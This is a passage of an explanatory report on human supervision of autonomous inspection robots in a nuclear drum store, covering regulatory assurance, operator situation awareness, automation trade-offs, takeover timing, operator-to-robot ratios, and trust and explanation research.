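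The evidence required increases with the risk. At the lowest level of assurance, the company can simply declare that it has met an objective. At the middle level, it needs supporting evidence, such as test results. At the highest level, a competent third party has to check the claim.

Some flights need only a declaration because they fit a published "standard scenario". STS-02, the scenario for flights beyond the pilot's sight, divides the work between the pilot, observers and the drone. It applies in thinly populated places, over ground that the company controls. The drone may fly up to one kilometre from the pilot, or up to two if observers are watching the sky for other aircraft. Without observers, it must follow a programmed route while it is out of sight. The drone must be able to keep itself inside a programmed volume of air. The pilot must be able to end the flight without relying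 on the automatic flight controls, much as a nuclear guard doesn't depend on the robot's main controller.

The US Federal Aviation Administration took the division further in a proposal of August 2025. An "operations supervisor" would be responsible for all of a company's flights, while "flight coordinators" would monitor individual drones and intervene through simplified commands. Manufacturers would declare that their designs comply with accepted industry standards. Because nobody would fly the aircraft by hand, a coordinator's skill with a joystick would no longer matter, and safety would depend more on the manufacturer's design and the company's procedures.

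### Where the burden of proof falls

| | UK nuclear site | EU factory | EU drone flight beyond sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | The licensee | The manufacturer | The company that flies the drone |
| Who checks it | ONR | Usually nobody before sale; a notified body for learned safety functions | The national aviation authority, unless a declaration is enough |
| What it must show | Risk is as low as reasonably practicable | The machine meets the listed requirements | The flight meets objectives that depend on its risk |
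| How the regime treats autonomy | As one option to justify against simpler ones | Through specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery | As a flight in which the pilot cannot intervene |
| What the supervising person can do | Whatever the safety case justifies | Start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position | Monitor the flight and end it |

The nuclear regime gives developers the most freedom but the least certainty. A licensee can propose any combination of robot, guard and operator, and may learn only late in the project that ONR finds the argument unconvincing. The factory regime is more predictable, but it relies on manufacturers to judge their own work honestly. The drone rules link the amount of checking to the risk of each flight, which would also be sensible for robots on the ground.

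None of the three regimes requires a formal proof of a robot's decisions or treats one as sufficient, but each allows one as evidence. Aviation does so most clearly. DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, explains how formal analysis can replace some reviews and tests, and American and European authorities recognise it. However, it was written for software in certified aircraft, and a company flying a small drone in the specific category may never use it. The Machinery Regulation doesn't prescribe a method of verification, but IEC 61508 recommends formal proof, among other techniques, at higher integrity levels.

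For nuclear sites, the 2021 white paper recommends formal methods, and a licensee could include an AJPF result in its safety case. For higher levels of assurance, the paper suggests that developers use more than one independently accredited tool and compare the kinds of error each detects. The licensee would therefore probably need to have AJPF assessed and then find a second tool that can check the same agent.

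## What an operator needs in order to supervise a robot

Most of these rules require someone who can step in. For the drum-store robot, that is the operator outside, who has a screen and a stop button.

### Situation awareness through a camera

Mica Endsley, the American engineer whose definition of situation awareness most researchers use, divides it into three levels: perception, understanding and anticipation. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark (2025) tested participants on all three in an aircraft simulator. A participant might have to say whether a fuel pump is on (perception), whether the tank is filling or emptying, which depends on several pumps (understanding), and whether the tank will fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds (anticipation).

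The table applies the levels to an operator who sees the drum store only through the robot's camera.

| Level | What the operator needs to know | How the camera gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | There is liquid on the floor | The camera points at the drums, and the liquid is below the picture |
| Understanding | The liquid comes from a drum and is spreading towards the robot | It looks like a reflection, and the operator can't smell it or walk round it |
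| Anticipation | It will block the robot's way out in about a minute | The picture is flat, so distances and speeds are hard to judge |

The operator also has to understand the robot itself, including which mode it is in. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. Although the crew could read the number they had set, they may have mistaken the mode and set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. An operator could make a similar mistake with the three-mode inspection robot, which ignores the operator's commands in two of its modes. An operator who thinks it is still in Patrol mode might spend the first half-minute of an emergency checking the joystick.

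### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, but its reasoning also applies to robots.

She begins by arguing that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. For example, the drum-store robot does the easy patrols, while the operator handles problems such as a leaning pallet or an unexplained liquid.

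The next premise is that people lose skills they don't use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Yet the operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

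The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. Someone who has to take over suddenly gets no such preparation and must act on very little information.

Her last premise concerns monitoring. She cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to catch the rare faults, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

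Bainbridge concludes that automation gives operators a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. As a result, the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

The argument is weaker where the machine can simply stop. Bainbridge accepts that automatic shutdown is the obvious solution when stopping is easy and cheap, as it often is for a wheeled robot. She also points out that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience. A robot that needed rescuing ten times a shift would keep its operator in practice. Her paper reviews other people's studies and doesn't measure how large these effects are.

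### What happens when the automation fails

An experiment published in 1995 tested part of the argument by having participants do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. The researchers varied how much of the decision the system made. When it failed, participants with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. The problem was smaller when participants had kept some control over the decisions. The likely explanation is that people who only check a program's choices process the information less actively than people who make the choices.

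A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined this experiment with 17 others, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely that order matched the order of the results. A correlation of +1 means that every step up in automation went with a higher result, −1 means that every step up went with a lower one, and 0 means no consistent pattern.

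| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen recovery from failures. The researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall further. The pattern was unusually strong in the 1995 experiment, where the level of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both situation awareness and performance after the failure.

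These figures measure how consistent the direction of the results was, not how many seconds or mistakes the automation added. Most of the experiments tested students, who had no skills built up over years to lose.

The trade-off was steepest where the software went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure appears to come from only two experiments, so it is less reliable than it looks. In the drum store, the same change would be from software that marks a bulging drum on the screen to software that decides what to do about it.

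Results from realistic workplaces are less clear. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study wasn't a fair test. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, reports that in a complex control task workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. For partially automated cars, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that earlier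 findings were mixed on workload and on how often drivers look away from the road.

A licensee can't settle this dispute, but it can test its own operators. It could let them supervise the robot for a few weeks, then make the robot fail without warning in a mock-up and time their response.

### What operators look at

An operator who has to take over must first be looking at the right part of the screen. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the eyes of 12 people with no special training while each watched two robots for eight minutes. The videos showed household tasks or a search of a hallway, with three camera views for each robot. Participants concentrated on a few of the six views.

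Participants tended to switch to the other robot when it was handling something or carrying out a task. They switched to robots that were idle or just driving less often than would be expected from the time the robots spent in those states. One participant reported getting bored when a robot became stuck. This is worrying because a robot that has stopped moving may be the one that needs help.

The study is clearly limited because participants watched the robots on recorded video and could not intervene. They also had to talk aloud to the robots to stay engaged, which may have changed where they looked. Still, the study suggests that the interface should draw attention to a stationary robot, since its own behaviour won't.

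In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested another way of directing attention, a vest that vibrates on the side of the danger. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone using camera views, the vest, or both. In each trial, up to three other vehicles approached from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. They could approach the car from eight directions and the drone from 14, spread over three heights. Participants then reported what they had noticed and rated their own awareness and workload.

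| Average self-rated awareness | Cameras only | Vest only | Cameras and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |

(The paper's text gives 23.69 for the ground vehicle with cameras and vest, but 25.45 matches the component scores.)

The vest raised the ratings without a significant change in workload. The drone was harder to monitor, with lower awareness and higher workload overall. The number of directions and the vibration patterns differed between the vehicles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of flight from the effect of a more complicated display.

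The ratings also may not reflect what participants knew. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this questionnaire more closely related to confidence than to accurate knowledge, and they don't report how often participants located the dangers correctly. A sound announced each danger about ten seconds into a trial, so the study didn't test whether people could stay alert through long uneventful periods. The vest would be worth trying in a drum store, but the test should count missed hazards over a full shift.

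### The time available for a takeover

For a takeover to work, several steps have to fit into the time before harm becomes unavoidable:

video delay + notice + understand + decide + act + command delay ≤ time available

Suppose the robot is driving at 0.5 metres per second when a pallet comes into view 2 metres ahead. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, so the brakes must engage within 1.875 metres, which gives the operator 3.75 seconds. The times in the table are invented but plausible.

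| Step | Fast connection | Slow connection |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| The operator notices the pallet | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Understands that the robot won't avoid it | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Decides to stop the robot | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Presses the button | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| The command reaches the brakes | 0.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Total | 3.3 s | 4.8 s |

The robot stops about 22 centimetres from the pallet with the fast connection, but with the slow one it hits the pallet before the command arrives. The same operator could prevent the collision over the slow connection if the robot drove at less than 0.4 metres per second. Even with the fast connection, an operator who spends two extra seconds looking at another screen will be too late.

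A person's takeover time also isn't fixed. In Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues' *When Context Dominates* (2026), drivers in a simulator took over from partly automated cars because of either a pedestrian or a crash ahead. The pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task had a smaller effect on how they controlled the car. For the drum store, this suggests timing takeovers separately for a misplaced pallet, a spreading liquid and a person in the aisle.

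According to Bainbridge, failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the possible harm is unacceptable, the process should not be built. The robot's collisions can develop that quickly, so an independent automatic guard should prevent them. The operator is better suited to slower problems, such as a drum that looks worse than it did last month.

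### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an employee behind the wheel was supposed to monitor it and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it reclassified her, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point to avoid braking for false alarms, so the warning sounded with about 0.2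 seconds left.

No driver can respond to a warning in 0.2 seconds, so the operator needed to see Herzberg without help from the car. To stop before reaching her at that speed, a car braking hard at 7 m/s² has to start about 1.4 seconds before it would otherwise hit her. If the operator could have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did, there would have been about 4.2 seconds to notice, understand, decide and brake. But the operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

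The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its test software was in control.

The Uber crash closely matches Bainbridge's account, since the operator's task was to watch for a rare event on an otherwise uneventful drive, though one crash can't show how often supervisors fail. Uber had also made the operator responsible for emergencies its software couldn't handle, and the warning came too late to help. A drum-store operator is at a further disadvantage, because the robot's camera may provide the only view.

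### How many robots can one person supervise?

A company that has made one robot reliable will want its operator to supervise several. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and their colleagues at Brigham Young University developed a simple estimate based on two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. The estimate is:

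number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise seven such robots, attending to the other six while the first works alone. This takes all of the operator's time, because each robot's cycle lasts 140 seconds and seven robots need 7 × 20 = 140 seconds of attention per cycle.

A more cautious estimate caps the operator's busy time at 70%, which allows 98 seconds of work in each cycle, enough for four robots but not five. This cap comes partly from an experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, published in 2007, in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were clearly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested 70% busy time as a threshold for predicting such a decline and noted that studies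 of air traffic controllers had found a similar drop. The threshold is a reasonable starting point for planning, but it is not a measured limit for people supervising ground robots.

The interaction time must also include finding out where the robot is and what it was doing. If this adds 20 seconds, the basic formula gives 120/40 + 1 = 4 robots, and the 70% ceiling reduces that to two. An interface that helps the operator catch up quickly can therefore double the number of robots one person can handle.

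Both estimates assume that the robots need help one at a time. Suppose instead that neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages, following an exponential distribution. With four robots, about 41% of calls for help arrive while the operator is busy with another robot, and the average wait across all calls is 11 seconds. With seven robots, 74% of calls have to wait, and the average wait across all calls is 32 seconds.

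Delays are worse when several robots stop for the same reason. If the store's wireless network fails briefly and all four robots stop, the last one waits a minute even if the operator deals with each in 20 seconds. That wait matters far more for a robot standing in liquid than for one in a clear aisle, so the interface has to show which robot to help first.

### Remote support for driverless taxis

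Driverless taxi companies report much higher ratios. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The Chinese company Pony.ai said in 2025 that it was aiming for one assistant for every 30 cars by the end of the year. The number of cars on the road per assistant is lower, because some of the fleet is always charging, parked or under repair.

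With 43 cars and the 70% ceiling, a person can give each car about one minute per hour. This is enough because the staff, unlike the operator in Tempe, don't have to watch a car continuously. The car requests help when, for example, it can't determine whether a lane is closed, and it still handles driving and collision avoidance while it waits. The ratio of cars to staff therefore depends mostly on how rarely the cars need help, and it is little evidence of how many video feeds one person could monitor.

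These services can also be delayed when many vehicles call at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo said that the surge caused delays, and some cars stopped and blocked traffic.

A company with several drum-store robots could copy this arrangement if each robot can wait safely. It would need to schedule enough staff for its worst hour, such as the hour after a network failure, rather than for an average one. The arrangement does not suit a robot that relies on its operator to prevent collisions, because even one person per robot may be too few for a long shift.

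### Interfaces and training that help

The evidence that best matches the drum store comes from an experiment that included radiation. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) had 16 people search a mock disaster site with a wheeled robot and analysed the results from 14 of them. The operators could steer the robot or let it follow a planned route, and they also had to solve puzzles throughout. In one of two five-minute trials, the screen also showed scores from 0 to 1 for the radiation risk, signs of human activity and interference with the laser scanner, and a warning sounded when a score rose.

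When participants had the scores, they changed the robot's level of autonomy sooner after the situation changed, and they rated their workload lower. They didn't find significantly more victims or complete the route significantly more often. The screen showed the radiation reading in both trials. The difference was that the software also interpreted it, which helps with the second level of situation awareness. The sound may explain some of the faster response. Ruan and colleagues compared 12 measures without correcting for multiple comparisons, and none of the differences would pass the strictest common correction. The result is promising enough to justify a larger trial.

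Bainbridge recommends automatic alarms for anything rare that needs a quick response, including alarms that sound when another alarm has failed. She also warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A drum-store robot with a failing wheel motor might keep correcting its steering until it can no longer move. The screen should therefore show how much the robot is correcting its steering, so the operator can call it back before it gets stranded.

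Another option is to leave some decisions to the operator. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. The meta-analysis supports keeping operators involved in choosing actions where recovery from failures matters, but it found no level of automation that completely avoided the trade-off. In the drum store, the robot could propose a route round a blocked aisle and the operator could approve it. This works only if the operator considers each proposal, which they may no longer do after approving 200 in a row.

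Bainbridge suggests training operators by letting them control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or on a simulator if that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how the process behaves, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators should also practise general ways of solving problems. Bainbridge considers it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

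This advice is sensible, but the meta-analysis can't show how well it works, because none of its 18 experiments exposed participants to automation failures in training. At the drum store, each operator could drive one patrol a week by remote control and rehearse a failed patrol in the mock-up every few months. If the job really requires continuous watching, the site should also change the person at the screen at least every half-hour.

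Sensors that monitor the operator are not yet a substitute. Smith and colleagues fitted 31 participants with six kinds of sensor, including eye tracking and brain activity, and tried to predict their answers to questions about the simulation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the predictions scored 0.14 for perception, 0.26 for anticipation and 0.00 for understanding. Such sensors might eventually detect that an operator has missed something on the screen, but in this experiment they did not usefully indicate whether the person had understood it.

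## Trust, reliance and explanation

An operator supervising several robots can't check everything they do, so the operator has to decide which reports to accept and which to investigate. To decide well, the operator needs an accurate idea of what each robot can do.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling or an action. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, uses it only for the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and trustworthiness is what the machine can actually do.

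| | What it is | How to measure it in the drum store |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The operator's attitude | Ask the operator to rate it |
| Reliance | The operator's behaviour | Count how often the operator accepts a report without opening the picture |
| Trustworthiness | A property of the robot | Compare the robot's reports with the true condition of the drums |

Trust and reliance don't always go together. An operator handling alerts from four robots at once may accept a report they doubt because they have no time to check it. Another may trust the robot completely but drive it by hand because setting up a patrol would take longer than doing the job manually. Lee and See therefore treat trust as only one influence on reliance, alongside others such as workload, situation awareness and the operator's confidence in their own skill.

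Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's reliability in the situation at hand. Suppose the drum-store robot photographs each drum and reports whether it is sound. Its reports are correct for 99% of bare drums but only 70% of drums wrapped in clear plastic. High trust is right for the bare drums, and it frees the operator to accept those reports unchecked and do other work. Accepting reports on wrapped drums unchecked is dangerous, because three in ten are wrong and some of those will describe a corroded drum as sound.

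If the store holds equal numbers of bare and wrapped drums, the robot is right 84.5% of the time. An operator who trusts every report to that degree has the right level of trust on average, but trusts reports on bare drums too little and reports on wrapped ones too much. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that differs between a machine's functions, and "temporal specificity" for trust that follows changes in its capability from moment to moment. For example, trust in the robot's reports should fall on a day when its camera lens is dirty.

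### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

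Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one drum in 1,000 is leaking, and the robot's leak detector catches 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of sound drums. In 100,000 inspections, it will flag 99 leaking drums and 999 sound ones, so only 9% of its alarms will be real. An operator who learns this may start to ignore the alarms. The operator is right to have little trust in any single alarm, but ignoring one is still a mistake, because a second look takes a minute and a missed leak could contaminate the aisle.

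Hiring people who distrust automation may not stop them from relying on it when they should not. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

### Following a faulty robot out of a building

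The best-known evidence of over-reliance on robots comes from *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the purpose of the study. A robot controlled by a hidden researcher, with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the conference room. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

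The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had entered, which had exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller tests of different failures. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives Robinette's count for all 42 volunteers, of whom 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it, and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 in the smaller tests followed it, some even when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

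The key group is small. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that has just made mistakes, the true share who would refuse could still be as high as 21%, by the calculation used earlier for failure-free trials. The participants' choice also wasn't obviously foolish, because the label indicated that evacuation was the robot's job, and a robot that is bad at finding a conference room might still have the right directions to the fire exits. Nor does following the robot prove trust, since someone in a smoky corridor may follow a guide they doubt.

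Wagner (2021), who worked on the 2016 staged-emergency experiment, warns in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers can't assume laboratory results show how people will react to a real emergency.

### Experiments with the opposite result

The same group found that people tolerated a robot's mistakes much less in a virtual maze. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) let participants choose before each of two rounds whether to use a robot guide. A good guide could reach the exit within 30 seconds. One bad guide took a roundabout route that lasted 90 seconds, and another stopped in a corner with no exit. Self-reported trust dropped by 53% when the robot performed poorly, and people who reported trusting it were much more likely to use it.

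In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues used a simulated office where a robot first led people in a figure of eight around some cubicles. When the emergency began, the robot pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. If the robot gave no message, about 12% of people followed it and 78% followed the crowd. Wagner reports that in another group's experiment, about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot's guidance.

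Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that the robot in the smoky hallway became an "authority figure" under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* offers two other possible reasons: a feeling of real danger may increase trust, and people may shift responsibility onto the robot. The simulations differed from the 2016 experiment in other ways too, such as the presence of a crowd, so comparing them can't show which factor mattered.

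A newer experiment shows that people can lose trust in a robot that is doing the right thing. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined for 30 seconds to help with a fire because it was helping someone else evacuate, which the player couldn't see. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from about 8 to between 4 and 5.

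None of these experiments tested trained operators of robots in hazardous work. Robinette, Howard and Wagner point out that an operator can take control of the robot, whereas an evacuee can only decide whether to follow it. Training doesn't necessarily make people warier. Lee and See cite a 1996 finding that pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did.

The 2016 result therefore can't predict how often a drum-store operator would overlook a fault. It is more relevant to a worker inside the store who hears an alarm and sees the robot drive towards a door. The site should tell its staff in advance that the robot is not an evacuation guide.

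### An architecture that answers "why?"

One way to improve operators' trust is to let them ask the robot for its reasons. Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture for this in their paper on the waste-store rover, written in 2022 and posted online in 2026. Its main component is the Central Executive, which consists of a BDI agent that makes the important decisions and an Explainer that answers questions about them. The Central Executive receives all the robot's information, and other components may exchange data directly only if it receives the same data at the same time. The Explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and the plans those beliefs triggered.

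The first kind of question is about something the robot has done. Suppose the rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when the agent forms the belief that an obstacle is in the way, so the rover goes to waypoint C instead. The operator asks, "Why did you go to C instead of B?" The Explainer looks up the change of plan and the belief behind it, then answers that the sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B and that the rover is not supposed to hit obstacles. It could also show a picture of the obstacle for the operator to check.

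The second kind is about something the robot won't do. A nuclear inspector might ask, "Why can't you go to waypoint X?" The rover has never tried, so the stored records contain no answer. The Explainer makes the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, and identifies what prevents the plan from running. In this case, the map shows that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. An inspector could ask such questions in a simulation before anyone connects the agent to a robot.

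Luckcuck and colleagues did not implement the architecture, and they expect that an existing agent would need changes to support these dry runs. The changes would need careful checking, because the inspector's question would move the robot if the trial reasoning sent a real movement command. Each answer also depends on the agent's beliefs at the time. An agent that refuses to go to X today might go there tomorrow with a different map, so the inspector's questions can't replace model checking.

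An explanation based on an agent's beliefs can accurately describe its reasoning and still be wrong about the world. If a reflection makes the scanner report a pallet that isn't there, the robot gives its actual reason for the detour when it says "there is an obstacle", even though the aisle is clear. A pallet that the scanner misses is worse, because the robot makes no detour for the operator to ask about.

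If an independent safety system stops the wheels, the Explainer has no record of the reason unless the safety system sends one. A one-way link could carry that record without letting the agent interfere with the safety system.

Luckcuck and colleagues cite three small user studies on what to include in an explanation. Two of them, with 30 and 38 participants, found that people often prefer explanations that mention the goal of an action. The 30-participant study also found that some actions are better explained by the conditions that allowed them, which in a Gwendolen program are the guards. The researchers who ran the 38-participant study suggested that the preferred explanations might have done well because they were longer and more detailed.

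In the third study, 16 stakeholders considered scenarios from safety-critical nuclear environments and said what they would want to know. Their answers are useful for designing the Explainer, but people can get the information they want and still make a bad decision.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested whether giving people a reason would persuade them to follow the robot instead of the crowd. About 60 people saw each of the four messages. The figure for no message comes from an earlier experiment in the same simulation.

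| What the robot's message contained | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 11.9% |
| A request to follow it | 22.0% |
| A request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| A request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 31.7% |
| A request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44.1% |

Only the last two results were significantly higher than the result without a message. According to the paper's abstract, even uninformative messages increase following, but according to its conclusion, this increase was not statistically significant.

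The two exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive message claimed an advantage that the robot's exit didn't have. Even so, the share of people who followed the robot was almost four times as high with that message as without one. In a second experiment, a much longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

In Webb and colleagues' game, half the players received only the message "I'm busy" when the robot declined to help. The others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

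| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation didn't prevent the initial drop, but trust then recovered almost completely. This may be an improvement in calibration, since the robot had a good reason and the explanation was true. However, the experiment didn't test a false or empty explanation, and a polite excuse might have worked just as well. Scores on a longer questionnaire fell by similar amounts in both groups, 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 with it. Players needed the robot for some of the fires whatever they thought of it, so the game couldn't show whether the explanation improved their decisions.

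Experiments with software that gives advice have measured people's decisions directly. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce over-reliance in a maze task when they made the program's answer easier to check. Ruan and colleagues ran the closest experiment with robots, at a mock disaster site. Interpreted risk scores helped people change the robot's level of autonomy sooner but didn't significantly increase the number of victims they found.

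These results suggest that an explanation improves decisions mainly when the operator can check it against something else. For the drum-store robot, the explanation "obstacle ahead" should come with the camera picture, and "too close to a drum" with the map. The experiments on advice didn't involve hazardous work, so a site would need to test this with its own operators. The site could include some false explanations in the test and count how many the operators accept.

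### Do certificates make operators less watchful?

A site that buys a verified robot will probably tell its operators that the robot has been verified, and they may then watch it less. Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". They also observe that people trust engineers they know nothing about because of the education and regulation behind the profession. A certificate could lead operators to trust a robot in the same way.

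Verification could help operators match their trust to what the robot can do. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that support trust: how well the machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers intended it for. A record of past patrols shows performance, an AJPF proof gives some of the information about how the robot works, and a certificate's stated use gives some of the information about its purpose. An operator who knows that the proof covers the robot's choices but not its scanner has good reason to watch for obstacles the scanner might miss, while an operator who hears only that the robot is "certified" has no such guidance.

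None of the experiments on evacuation or firefighting compared people who were told that a robot had been approved with people who were not. The closest comparison is between two messages used by Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues. When the message described the robot as an "emergency robot", 31.7% of people followed it, compared with 25% when it was described as just a "robot", but the difference was not significant. The label also came from the robot itself, whereas a certificate comes from an independent body.

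To test this directly, researchers would give three groups of trained operators the same robot with the same record. They would tell the first group nothing about approval, the second that the robot is verified and certified, and the third exactly what the proof and the certificate cover. During long, mostly uneventful shifts, they would plant some hazards that the robot's verified safety system could handle, such as a bare pallet in the aisle, and others that the proof and the certificate don't cover, such as liquid spreading from a drum.

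Operators who paid less attention to the pallets might be using their time sensibly. If the second group missed more of the spreading liquid than the first, the certificate would have made them less safe. If the third group didn't miss more than the first, the remedy would be to explain the certificate's limits.

The experiment would be expensive, which may discourage anyone from running it. Suppose operators normally notice 80% of the hazards outside the certificate, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. By the standard formula, they need about 290 such hazards in each group. The hazards must be rare for the work to resemble real supervision. At one per shift, each group of 20 operators would have to work about 15 shifts per person, and probably more, because shifts by the same person are not independent. Eye tracking could give an earlier indication, since it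 records continuously where operators look, but an operator who looks at the robot less often doesn't necessarily miss more hazards.

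## The operator as part of the safety argument

A certificate may lead operators to watch a robot less closely, even though the safety argument behind the certificate may depend on their watching. According to *Verifying autonomous systems*, the safety argument in aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with suitable information and controls will act to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely covers the pilot's behaviour beyond that.

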